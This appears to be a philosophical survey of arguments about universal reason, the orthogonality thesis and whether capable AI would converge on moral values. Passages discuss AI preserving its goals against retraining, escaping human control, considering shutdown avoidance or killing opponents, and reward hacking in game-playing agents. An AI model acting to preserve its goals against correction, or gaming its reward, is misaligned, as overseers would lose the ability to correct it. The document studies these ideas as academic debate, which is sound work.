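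The counting argument is therefore weak against philosophers who offer a reason why every mind must accept something. Constitutivists, for example, argue from what it is to be an agent, not from a sample of agents. The argument works better against someone who believes that all minds would accept an argument because every mind they can imagine does. Yudkowsky thinks people usually form such beliefs by imagining what they themselves would do in the other mind's place. He is equally wary of claims that *no* mind would do something.

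### The little grey man

Yudkowsky's physical argument doesn't depend on how many minds there are:

1. Suppose a mind accepts an argument at a certain moment. Its acceptance is a physical event, such as a transistor putting out +3 volts.
2. Someone could build a near-copy of this mind, with a device that sets the same transistor to −3 volts at that moment. (Yudkowsky imagines a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor.)
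3. An output of −3 volts means that the near-copy does not accept the argument.
4. So the argument does not persuade every possible mind.

The argument could persuade the near-copy only if something stopped the grey man, and nothing built into the system could do that. Yudkowsky concludes that whether an argument compels agreement depends on the mind that processes it.

One might question the third step. If the transistor changes only how the mind reports its verdict, the near-copy has still accepted the argument. The builder would have to change the verdict itself and everything the mind later does because of it. That is harder, but it seems possible because those later effects are physical too. The construction therefore still refutes the persuasion claim.

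The near-copy's existence doesn't show that it is rational. It rejects the argument because of the grey man, without finding a flaw in it, so the argument could be valid and the near-copy wrong to reject it. This means that neither the validity claim nor the ends claim is refuted.

The construction also doesn't show that dissenting minds are common. We can build a dissenting near-copy of any mind that agrees, but we can do the reverse too. And people who design artificial minds don't pick them at random from everything physics allows. They might succeed in building minds that respond to good arguments, even if countless other designs would not.

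### Leaving out broken minds

Defenders of universal reason can say that they never meant to include minds whose circuits have been sabotaged, just as someone who claims that everybody can see that 2 + 2 = 4 does not mean to include people in comas. Yudkowsky had expected some opponents to say that anything that reasons differently is not a mind "by definition". That definition would make the persuasion claim trivial, so its defenders need a test for a working mind that does not mention the arguments in question.

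One proposal is to count only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment, meaning that wanting something makes them more likely to get it. A mind that wants to stay alive, believes that a certain drink would kill it, and concludes that it should therefore have the drink would soon die. Minds that never drew conclusions from what they believed, or never learned from experience, would also do badly almost anywhere. So some general habits of reasoning may well be close to universal among functioning minds.

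This does not extend to every particular argument. Imagine a mind that works normally except that it can never accept that 17 × 23 = 391. If it lays a floor with 17 rows of 23 tiles and counts them, it will get 391 and be puzzled. It could stop trusting its counting, which would disrupt much else that it does, or it could treat this one product as a strange exception and carry on. Being unable to follow an argument can even help a mind survive. For example, a courtier who sincerely cannot follow the case against the king's claim to the throne may live longer as a result.

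We could use a stricter test and count only minds that form true beliefs about nearly everything they study. Such minds would accept most good proofs and probably most well-supported science. Whether they would also accept moral truths depends on whether there are any to discover, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

The test of functioning also does not narrow down a mind's final goals. The sand counter passes because wanting to count sand leads it to count a great deal of it. If we altered it so that it could never accept another creature's pain as a reason to help, the change need not make any of its predictions or plans fail. The mind that could not accept the result of a multiplication, by contrast, would be puzzled by the tiles. This is one reason to think that a highly capable mind could have almost any final goal, a claim Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis.

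### The ghost and the empty philosopher

Yudkowsky thinks people find universal arguments plausible because they picture a ghost in the machine. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, he notes that people often react to the idea of designing a friendly AI by saying that an AI able to change its own code would remove any constraints. He asks where the decision to remove them would come from. People imagine a programmer giving orders to a servant, who can refuse the unreasonable ones. But there is nobody inside the computer to read the code, because the code is the AI. Programmers could design an AI to review its own code and object to parts of it, but the code would also be doing the reviewing.

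The persuasion claim would be easier to believe if every mind contained a ghost, the same reasonable core that a good enough argument would eventually reach. Kant's free will, with every inclination set aside, is uncomfortably close to such a ghost, and Yudkowsky in effect asks what such a will would be made of.

However, someone can believe in universal reason without believing in a ghost in the machine. Korsgaard suggested that every rational being might have a capacity to be moved by principles of pure reason. This capacity could be an ordinary part of how a brain or a program works. If so, Yudkowsky's argument shows only that the capacity has to arise through evolution, learning or design.

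One reader of *No Universally Compelling Arguments* proposed giving an AI a lot of knowledge about what people consider right and wrong, and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would make that judgement. The reader answered that if we already knew, the AI would be no cleverer than we are. This is a fair point about the AI's conclusions, since the programmers of a chess computer can't predict its moves either. But they have to specify what counts as winning, and the proposal includes no equivalent for ethics.

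People have the same picture in mind when they complain that a Bayesian's prior is arbitrary because someone else could start from a different one, as the two reasoners with the barrel did. According to Yudkowsky, they are imagining an "ideal philosopher of perfect emptiness", who begins with no assumptions and whom we could convince of everything from scratch. He thinks that a mind stripped of every assumption and habit of inference would be more like a rock than an open-minded listener.

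In *Created Already In Motion*, he explains that the rock lacks what he calls dynamics, the processes a mind must actually carry out besides storing beliefs. Carroll's Tortoise has plenty of premises but lacks the process of adding a conclusion to them. One reader objected that the mind would need a second dynamic telling it to carry out the first, and so on for ever. But a dynamic is something the mind does, not an instruction it has to read and obey.

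Yudkowsky applies this to action with an invented word, "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that a toddler is on the train tracks, and that if a toddler is on the tracks, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. It will do nothing unless it also has a process that turns the actions it considers fuzzle into movements. Teaching it that acting on such beliefs is fuzzle would not help, for the same reason that a further desire did not help Dreier's man reach for his persimmon.

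A judgement internalist could say that "fuzzle" cannot mean "right" for this mind, because a mind that sincerely judged the rescue to be right would feel some motivation to carry it out. That may be true, but the mind still doesn't attempt the rescue. We could argue it into using our moral vocabulary correctly without changing its goals.

### Why anything does not go

Yudkowsky denies that "the sky is blue" would be just an opinion if some mind could never be persuaded of it, though he says the people his conclusion horrifies tend to assume this. Neither of his arguments is specific to morality. The grey man can make a near-copy reject a mathematical proof as easily as a moral argument, and we do not conclude that the proof is a matter of taste. By 2013 some people were citing his conclusion as a refutation of moral realism, but by that reasoning it would also refute geology, since some possible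 mind would go on believing that the Earth is a few thousand years old whatever evidence we showed it.

We still need some reason to trust our own starting points over those of other minds. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky imagines minds that consider simpler theories less likely to be true and think an event less likely the more often it has happened. Their predictions keep failing. Asked why they keep using this method, they reply that it has never worked before, which by their standards is an excellent reason. We can hardly call this circular without admitting that we do something similar when we trust past experience because trusting it has worked in the past.

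Yudkowsky accepts that this is a kind of loop, but denies that it protects an assumption from criticism. We can use our brains to examine how reliable they are, and sometimes we find faults and correct them. He thinks religious people lose their faith this way, by noticing while they still believe that their prayers go unanswered. He contrasts this with a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but nothing explains how the writing could have come to match the facts about helium. Natural selection does explain why our brains expect familiar patterns to continue, since animals that expected the opposite would quickly have died out.

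We know about natural selection only through the sort of reasoning we are trying to justify. Yudkowsky concedes this. He also concedes that most randomly generated minds would still be wrong after settling into a coherent set of beliefs. His defence can reassure people who already reason roughly as we do, but it would not persuade a mind that expects the future to reverse the past.

Mathematics, science and morality all lack arguments that would persuade every mind, but evolution gives us more reason to trust our predictions than our values. An animal with badly mistaken expectations about predators tends to get eaten, so we have some reason to think that evolution made our expectations roughly accurate. But as Street argued against the realists, evolution would favour parents who loved their children whether or not it was an independent truth that children matter. Yudkowsky can accept this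 difference because he does not think moral truth is independent of human values in the way that Street's realists do.

### What "right" means

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky proposes that when people call something right, they are applying a very complicated standard. It covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice was done, and much else, and nobody can write it all down. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them, so people can be mistaken about what is right. Yudkowsky can therefore say that our ancestors were wrong to think they should enslave defeated enemies.

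The standard is also fixed. Yudkowsky says that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing people would still not be right. He uses "right" to mean the standard he has now, not whatever he would care about after taking the pill. Similarly, nobody would become taller if we all began using the word "metre" for a shorter length.

This gives moral statements a kind of objectivity, because it is wrong for Caligula to torture people whatever he thinks of torture. But the account does not give Caligula a reason to stop. Yudkowsky's example of a mind with alien goals is one that wants only to make paperclips. It could learn exactly what human beings mean by "right" and carry on making paperclips, and Yudkowsky accepts that no moral argument would make it stop. This is close to Foot's early view of the amoralist. Yudkowsky's account therefore does not support the ends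 claim, if that claim is about what reason requires.

A mind with other goals could give the same account of its own standard. The sand counter might have a word for whatever promotes counting, and insist, without making a mistake, that counting would still deserve the word even if a pill made the sand counter love children instead. The pill example shows that a standard need not change when our desires do, but not that our standard is better than the sand counter's.

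G. E. Moore argued that for any proposed definition of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it really are good, so the definition fails. Yudkowsky answered that his complicated standard and the word "right" refer to the same thing, although neither he nor the person he is talking to can spell it out. If they could, asking whether the standard was right would be like asking whether A equals A. A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* objected that the other person's "right" refers to that person's own standard, which may be different. Two people arguing about euthanasia might then both be saying something true, and so not really disagree. Smith had raised a similar worry about people who discuss reasons.

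Yudkowsky's answer depends on human psychology. He expects the standards of neurologically intact humans to overlap a good deal because they share a brain design. He thinks many of their disagreements might disappear if they knew all the facts and had a million years to reflect, though he allows that they might not. In one of his examples, three people find a pie, and one of them, a psychopath, demands all of it. Yudkowsky says that a fair division is still a third each, whatever the psychopath thinks, but he does not claim that saying so will change the psychopath's mind.

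One part of moral thinking, the means-end rule, does seem to apply more widely. If it is right to save a child from a train, and flipping a switch would save her, then it is right to flip the switch, and right to press a button that flips it. Yudkowsky recalls that he never thought to doubt this, even when he was prepared to doubt the value of happiness. The sand counter also values whatever helps it to count. One person's inability to doubt something is weak evidence about all possible minds, but Dreier gave an independent reason to treat the means-end rule as special.

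### Wei Dai's six alternatives

*Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014) sets out six positions Wei Dai found plausible. He wrote it partly because he thought other people were too certain of their own positions.

| | Are there facts about what every mind should value? | What happens to goals? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Most intelligent beings discover these facts and come to share similar preferences |
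| 2 | Yes | Most have a part of the mind that responds to these facts but does not fully control them, so they share some values and differ in others |
| 3 | No, but there are correct ways to turn emotions, drives and conflicting desires into consistent preferences | Different individuals can correctly reach different preferences |
| 4 | No, and there is no correct way to form preferences either | Each person's reflection settles on values they can call their own |
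| 5 | No, as in 4 | The same person's reflection could end in different places, depending perhaps on whether they had a cup of coffee first |
| 6 | No, and there are no facts about what is rational | No way of choosing counts as the rational one |

The little grey man example is consistent with all six positions, so a person can agree with Yudkowsky that no argument would persuade every mind and still hold any of them. Even on the first position, only *most* intelligent beings would come to agree, and Dai allows for an occasional mind that cares only about paperclips. The ends claim is true on positions 1 and 2 and false on the other four. The validity claim, as it applies to choice, is false only on position 6.

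Dai puts Yudkowsky at position 3 or 4, using "moral facts" for something that most intelligent beings could discover and would find at least somewhat motivating. Yudkowsky does say that there are facts about what every intelligent being should value, but his "should" refers to the human standard, which he expects few non-human minds to discover or care about. In a reply below Dai's post, a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, accepts "3-4" on Dai's terms. The commenter rejects the idea of a fact that would motivate every possible mind that knew it, arguing that this mistakes the way certain facts affect *us* for a feature of the facts themselves.

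The choice between positions 3 and 4 matters to someone like Gustafsson's academic, whose preferences about jobs are circular. If the academic reflects for a year and settles on an order of preference, then on position 4 that order is simply what the academic values. On position 3, the order could still be wrong, because the academic might have resolved the conflict in the wrong way.

Dai deliberately excludes agreement that comes from cooperation, so position 1 would not be true just because most intelligent beings merged their preferences in some grand bargain. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* (2025) argues that this line is hard to draw in practice. It gives the example of two AI systems that both decide against occupying many star systems, but for different reasons. One might be keeping to a kind of bargain with other agents. Someone who saw only their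 restraint could easily conclude that the two systems had come to share a final goal.

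## The orthogonality thesis and the moral realist's reply, 2012 to 2026

Yudkowsky's little grey man tampers with a mind to make it reject an argument. But people who expect an advanced AI to become moral by its own efforts are imagining a mind that works extremely well. Bostrom addressed this expectation in 2012 with his orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He meant that an agent could in principle combine more or less any final goal with more or less any degree of intelligence.

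The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it does not imply that programmers could easily give a machine any goal they liked. Bostrom thinks a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would be easier to build than one with human values.

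Bostrom limits "intelligence" to skill in means-end reasoning because he wants to know what machines would do, and a machine that plans well can change the world whether or not its goals are rational in some fuller sense. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. The thesis therefore leaves the ends claim open. It also leaves the convergence claim open, since most capable minds might tend towards similar goals even if exceptions were possible.

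The orthogonality thesis would be easy to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone, because a mind could then learn everything about right and wrong without gaining a new motive. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if some moral beliefs do motivate, because a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them, or a mind might become highly intelligent without acquiring them. He adds that someone might build a capable system so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

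### Building a clever mind with any goal

Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, a paper of 2013, tried to show that such minds could exist by describing how to make them. He set aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple it, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. For the rest, he began with AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises whatever reward it receives. We can attach the reward to counting sand or to curing diseases, and the method of pursuing it stays the same. (Leike and Hutter later showed that a bad prior can make AIXI behave foolishly, but that problem doesn't favour one goal over another.)

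No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an equally unrealistic agent that wants sand counted and tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would count it. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the agent is not. Anyone who thinks no efficient sand counter could exist must say that the agent would fail. They must also say that a rich human society would fail even if it tried for a million years, and that no course of training or evolution could produce such a machine.

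An opponent could answer these claims by saying that a society might count sand very efficiently without having that as a final goal, because its members would be counting for their wages. An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* suggests a way round this. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at whatever the gunman wants. We could build a machine that works the same way, in which a simple part monitors the counting and threatens to erase a cleverer part if the counting stops. The machine as a whole may not value sand, but it would keep counting as if it did.

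The draft also argues directly against convergence. If nearly all superintelligent machines would become moral whatever their builders wanted, then builders with immoral goals would have to fail nearly every time they tried to prevent it. The draft asks why these failures should all produce machines with the same goals instead of different ones. A moral realist can reply that a teacher who tries to make clever pupils believe that 17 × 23 is 400, or 380, will keep failing, and the pupils will all arrive at 391. But this explains why clever minds would share a belief, and the draft's question is about goals.

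Armstrong concludes that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the final goals of machines that people could build, but he doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for such machines.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Bostrom argues that a clever machine that started out with a foolish goal would usually have a reason not to change it, because an agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if it still wants it later. He calls this goal-content integrity, also known as goal preservation.

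*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. Because it has not yet changed its goal, it compares the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips. It might make a million if it kept its goal, but would use the same steel for thumbtacks if it switched. So it keeps its goal, and more intelligence would only help it foresee these outcomes more clearly.

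An agent with a motive to preserve its goal may still be unable to do so. Programmers might retrain it, or its goal might drift because of a fault it didn't notice.

Human beings seem to change their final goals on purpose. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. He suggests that they may already have wanted to become someone who cares about another person in that way. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024), Dung proposes that we could count only basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as final goals in humans, since nobody revises those. This isn't convincing, because hunger strikers override the drive for food, and it is odd to deny that parents love their children for their own sake. Dung also suggests, more convincingly, that humans and machines are so different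 that intelligence and final goals could be independent in machines even if they are not in us.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reports that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a clever machine with the goal of making paperclips couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, and that its real goal would have been to maximise them until it found something worthier.

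This answer makes goal preservation true of any agent that judges everything by one fixed goal, but it does so by reclassifying every counterexample, so that any goal a mind gave up on reflection turns out not to have been its final goal. Häggström admits that the reasoning is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a very intelligent mind can have fixed final goals, which his opponents doubt.

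### Threats, promises and bargains

An agent will sometimes decide to change its goal even when it judges the change by its present goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, its captor will make 10¹⁷ paperclips, a heap the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, and look after them. Pretending to obey won't work, because the captor can read the paperclip maker's code. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because it works out that obeying leads to more paperclips.

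Häggström does not include the chance of a bluff, but we can add it. Suppose the paperclip maker could make 10¹⁸ paperclips if it refused and its captor did nothing, and that it would end up with none if it obeyed and got nothing in return. Let p be the probability that the captor means what it says. Obeying is then better when

p × 10¹⁷ > (1 − p) × 10¹⁸,

which means that p must be greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. (Some decision theorists think an agent should be the kind that never gives in to such threats, so that nobody has a reason to make them. Häggström notes that his example seems not to work on an agent of this kind.)

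The captor's threat leads the paperclip maker to adopt a new final goal without showing that ecosystems are worth preserving. The captor could have used the same threat to produce the opposite change. So the example shows that communication can change a final goal, but it doesn't support the ends claim.

Miller and his co-authors describe less violent cases. In one, a machine promises to reward Alice if she helps it. She knows that once she has helped, rewarding her will no longer serve its goal, so she refuses. If the machine could visibly change its goal so that it hated breaking promises, she would help, and the machine would be better off even by the standard of its old goal. Such a change helps the machine only if it cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly observe its goal.

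An agent that makes such changes may end up with a goal it would originally have rejected. In another of their cases, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and both adopt the goal of valuing paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 of each, and surrender would leave 1,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' shared goal, war is worth (100 + 100)/2 = 100 and surrender is worth (0 + 1,000)/2 = 500, so both surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips. It would have fought under its original goal, since 100 paperclips are better than none. It could have avoided this by making its first change in a way that ruled out later changes that were bad by its original goal, though its ally might then have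 trusted it less.

Miller and colleagues use such cases to separate two readings of the orthogonality thesis. On the strong reading, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal in every environment. On the weak reading, each combination is possible in at least some environment. Their cases tell only against the strong reading, because a machine with no rivals would have nobody to impress or appease. Bostrom wrote about what is possible "in principle" and listed several such exceptions himself, so the weak reading seems closer to what he meant. (They also argue that fierce competition could push surviving machines towards nearly the same goal, which is an argument from selection.)

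### Two senses of "intelligence"

The usual argument that AI might destroy humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that both premises are true only if they use "intelligence" in different senses. A machine could escape our control through general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

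Müller and Cannon then ask whether "intelligence" could have the same meaning in both premises. General intelligence seems unsuitable for the orthogonality thesis, since people can reflect on their goals and give them up, and a mind with more of the same intelligence should be able to do so too. Instrumental intelligence seems too narrow to be dangerous, since a chess program that considers only the board is no threat. To become one, it would have to notice that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing its opponents would help. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can consider such things wouldn't also consider whether winning matters. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a Go-playing superintelligence could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but not that some things are more important than Go.

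Häggström replies that it could think of both but might not accept both, since intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. To a machine that cares only about Go, he says, "better" means "leads to more wins", so it would correctly reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it if both lead to the same number of wins. He sees no need for a second kind of intelligence, because he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal.

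It is not clear why the machine should use "better" in this way. It could learn what people mean by the word, as Yudkowsky's paperclip maker could learn what we mean by "right". Häggström gives a stronger reply, that the machine might agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, and simply not care. It has a motive to think about its power supply, because that affects whether it wins, but it seldom has such a motive to change its mind about winning. So there is a non-arbitrary line between what the machine is able to consider and what its goal gives it a reason to act on.

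Müller and Cannon briefly consider a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation. They wonder whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. But a machine that lacks moral motives may have many others. Their criticism works better against anyone who says that a machine intelligent enough to outwit us would be unable to see what is wrong with its goal. Bostrom's thesis does not require that, and Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

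### From moral truth to a moral machine

Häggström allows that his reply could fail if there are moral truths and knowing them moves any sufficiently intelligent mind to act. Dung sets out an argument for that conclusion, which he credits to earlier work by Häggström:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
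4. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what it morally ought to do.

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of premises needed to make a superintelligence act morally. The first premise is moral realism and the third is judgement internalism. He doubts that all the premises are true.

Popular versions of the argument often leave the third premise unstated. Their proponents say that a mind millions of times cleverer than any human would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and so would stop making paperclips. It would need to master mathematics to take over the world, and it would be strange if it grasped mathematical truths but missed moral ones. They add that imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves nothing, because we can also imagine a brilliant scientist who denies evolution. This is a fair warning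 against relying on imagination, but the paperclip maximiser, unlike the scientist, may have no false beliefs.

Dung reports how metaethicists answered the relevant questions in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers:

| | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards the opposite view | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
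| Judgement internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

Moral realism and internalism are both respectable views, but the argument requires both to be true. If the two views were statistically independent, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, in which case the share would be smaller. The survey had no question about whether moral truths are knowable.

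Even if all three premises are true, the argument shows only that a superintelligence would have *some* motivation to be moral. A person who ought to be working may have some motivation to work and still read another chapter. Likewise, a superintelligence that wants paperclips much more than it wants to do right will make paperclips.

### What internalism does and doesn't imply

Dung grants the strong form of internalism, on which moral judgement always motivates, but argues that strong internalism still would not make the machine moral. His example is an amoralist who teaches moral philosophy, writes excellent papers on ethics and gives other people good advice, but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually allow that such people can exist, but they deny that these people sincerely judge that they ought to do anything. When an amoralist says that lying is wrong, perhaps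 he means only that other people call it "wrong".

On Dung's reading, internalism is a claim about when to describe someone as making a moral judgement, not a prediction that clever people will come to care about morality. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. A strong internalist would conclude that the machine had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that conclusion would not make the machine any less dangerous.

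The realist therefore seems to use "know" in two senses, much as Müller and Cannon accuse their opponents of doing with "intelligence". If knowing moral truths means being able to state and apply them, a superintelligence would presumably know them, but this knowledge need not motivate it. If knowing them also requires sincere moral judgement in the internalist's sense, the knowledge would motivate it, but a superintelligence is not guaranteed to have it. A mind without this second kind of knowledge could still predict every moral opinion we hold and answer every exam question in ethics. The realist can say that such a mind is missing something important, but this would not show up as a lack of skill.

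Dung also offers some evidence for the orthogonality thesis from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward that its designers choose. The same methods can train systems to pursue a wide variety of rewards, including silly ones. Some systems that play video games have learned to circle forever, collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. In a thin sense of "goal", the reward seems to determine the system's final goal without limiting its skill. Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether every reward could produce a machine able to handle the full range of real tasks, and that the point may not carry over to systems trained in other ways. Superintelligence would require that range, so the video game examples can't settle whether the thesis is true.

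### Failing to respond to a known reason

Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Smith held a view of this kind. Dung notes that such views allow for a superintelligence that is unmoved by its moral judgements, since it might not be normal or rational in the required sense, and then moves on to the stronger view. But the version about rationality deserves more attention, because it fits a realist who thinks that failing to respond to a known reason is irrational. Dreier's man who wants a persimmon but doesn't reach for it seems irrational in this way. This realist would say the same of a machine that knows people's suffering is a reason to stop but carries on.

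Dung argues that a machine with perfect moral understanding would have no motive to revise its goal, because it would be moved only by what serves the goals it already has. This realist thinks that recognising a reason can create a motive by itself, at least in a rational mind. Dung does not refute that view, so he cannot rely on his claim about motivation against this realist.

If the realist is right, the ends claim is true and the paperclip maker is irrational, but it doesn't follow that the paperclip maker will stop. The realist could insist that a superintelligence is fully rational by definition, and would therefore respond to every reason it knew about. But then a machine that could outplan all of humanity while ignoring our suffering would not count as a superintelligence, and we would have just as much reason to be afraid of it.

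A more ambitious realist might say that responding to reasons is a single ability, so a mind that responded superbly to evidence would also respond to moral reasons. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something similar about how minds learn. If responding to reasons were a single ability, intelligence would limit which final goals a mind could have. But that would be a discovery about how minds work, and it does not follow from the claim that ignoring a moral reason is irrational. The sand counter could ignore everyone's suffering and still predict and plan perfectly well.

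Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, offers a more cautious version of the realist's hope. She says there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to share moral values if moral truths are like mathematical ones, though she does not assert that moral realism is true. She is not certain they would converge, partly because we don't know what the moral truths are or how anyone discovers them. She also holds that an agent can recognise an obligation without fulfilling it. We can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and in her view a free agent must be able to do wrong.

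This is hard to reconcile with her further claim that, if there are moral truths and AI systems are genuine agents, they will differ from us only where our list of values departs from those truths. An agent that is free to do wrong could know the right list, agree that we have it too, and still choose something else. The comparison with mathematics has a similar weakness, because a human and a machine that accept the same proof share a belief but may want to use the theorem for different things.

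A machine that acted on moral truths would not necessarily do what we wanted. Sekatskaya argues that it would have a duty to disobey us if our instructions conflicted with morality. Häggström mentions an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). If morality required us to create as much pleasure as possible, a moral machine might turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever arrangement felt the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested that we might agree to this for almost the entire accessible universe but keep the Milky Way for ourselves, though the machine would have no reason to accept that exception.

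Häggström also describes possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and full agreement, following a suggestion of Armstrong's. We can think of a machine that revises its goals as moving through a space of possible goals until it reaches one it no longer revises. It could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but at only one point if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might instead be a few dozen such points, and the one it reached would depend on where it started.

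## Whether capable minds would come to share values: arguments from learning and selection, 2011 to 2026

The convergence claim is about the values capable minds tend to develop, so it could be true even if a few minds that resist persuasion made the persuasion claim false. The orthogonality thesis is instead about which minds are possible.

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI often confuse these questions and treat an unfriendly AI as likely because it is possible. People who expect machines to agree with one another also have to show more than that agreement is possible. They have to describe a process that would lead minds with different starting points to agree.

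Since 2011, writers have proposed several processes that might lead capable minds to share values. Even if one of them works, the shared value might not be a moral one. It might only help the minds survive, as an appetite for food helps animals. Or they might share it only because they have a common history.

### Goals in terms that a better theory replaces

An agent has to define its goal in terms of things it believes exist, and a better theory may leave those things out. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. An ontology is a model of what the world contains. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can define its goal by their movements. If it then learns quantum physics, it finds that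 atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new model may not include them. In that case, the agent understands the world better but can't tell which states of it to prefer.

Programmers could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own inputs, as AIXI has, because those stay the same whatever it learns. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about what it does to the world, and the agent might manipulate its inputs instead.

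De Blanc proposes translating the goal into the new model. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four places. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. His method searches for the translation that lets each model reproduce the other's behavior as closely as possible. To predict a step in the five-place corridor, for example, the agent should be able to translate its position into the old model, take the step there and translate the result back.

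The best translation his program found matched the new ends with the old ends. It matched the new second and fourth places with the old second and third, and treated the new middle place as roughly half of each. So the agent still walks to the right end. Other goals would translate less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second place, the same translation would give the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, so the agent would mildly like a place it hadn't known about.

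Learning can change what an agent wants, but this doesn't make different agents' goals converge. By the same method, an agent that wanted to stand at the left end of the corridor would still want to. The two agents could share a perfect map and walk in opposite directions. Learning physics might likewise force the sand counter to decide what counts as a grain, and the paperclip maker to decide what counts as a paperclip, without making their goals more alike.

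De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it needs too much computation to work on large models. Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, thinks that surviving a real crisis takes a less rigid mind. Most people cope well when their picture of the world changes. Gillis credits the many partly separate processes in a human brain, which respond to the change in different ways and then merge again. The person's values shift a little as a result. If only minds built like this can survive such crises, he argues, any mind able to do pioneering science must let its values drift. It may then adopt one of the goals he calls "global attractors", which minds tend to reach from many starting points. He suggests that one such goal is keeping as many options open as possible.

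On this view, a machine rigid enough to stick to paperclips could not do the science it would need to outwit us. But the argument works only if a mind has no other way to survive a crisis, which Gillis doesn't show. A mind could use a new theory to predict what will happen and an old one to judge whether it likes the result. Physicists who think a table is mostly empty space can still prefer one table to another. And keeping options open is useful to a torturer as well as to a doctor, so a mind drawn to that goal need not become moral. Gillis himself expects that a dangerous machine might drift towards some alien goal before doing harm.

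### Learning to notice what matters morally

Peter Railton connects learning with morality more directly. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. A nurse uses this capacity when she notices a patient's embarrassment and draws the curtain. In his *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, he asked whether the methods used to train machines to play games and translate languages could also train them to cooperate, identify moral issues and work out suitable responses with others.

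If so, a mind would not need a separate moral faculty. Noticing that a patient is embarrassed would take the same kind of learning as noticing that she has a fever. Railton had already argued that human moral intuitions come from sophisticated systems of rational learning. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* grants that the learning is sophisticated, but denies that philosophers can therefore rely on their moral intuitions without giving reasons to trust them.

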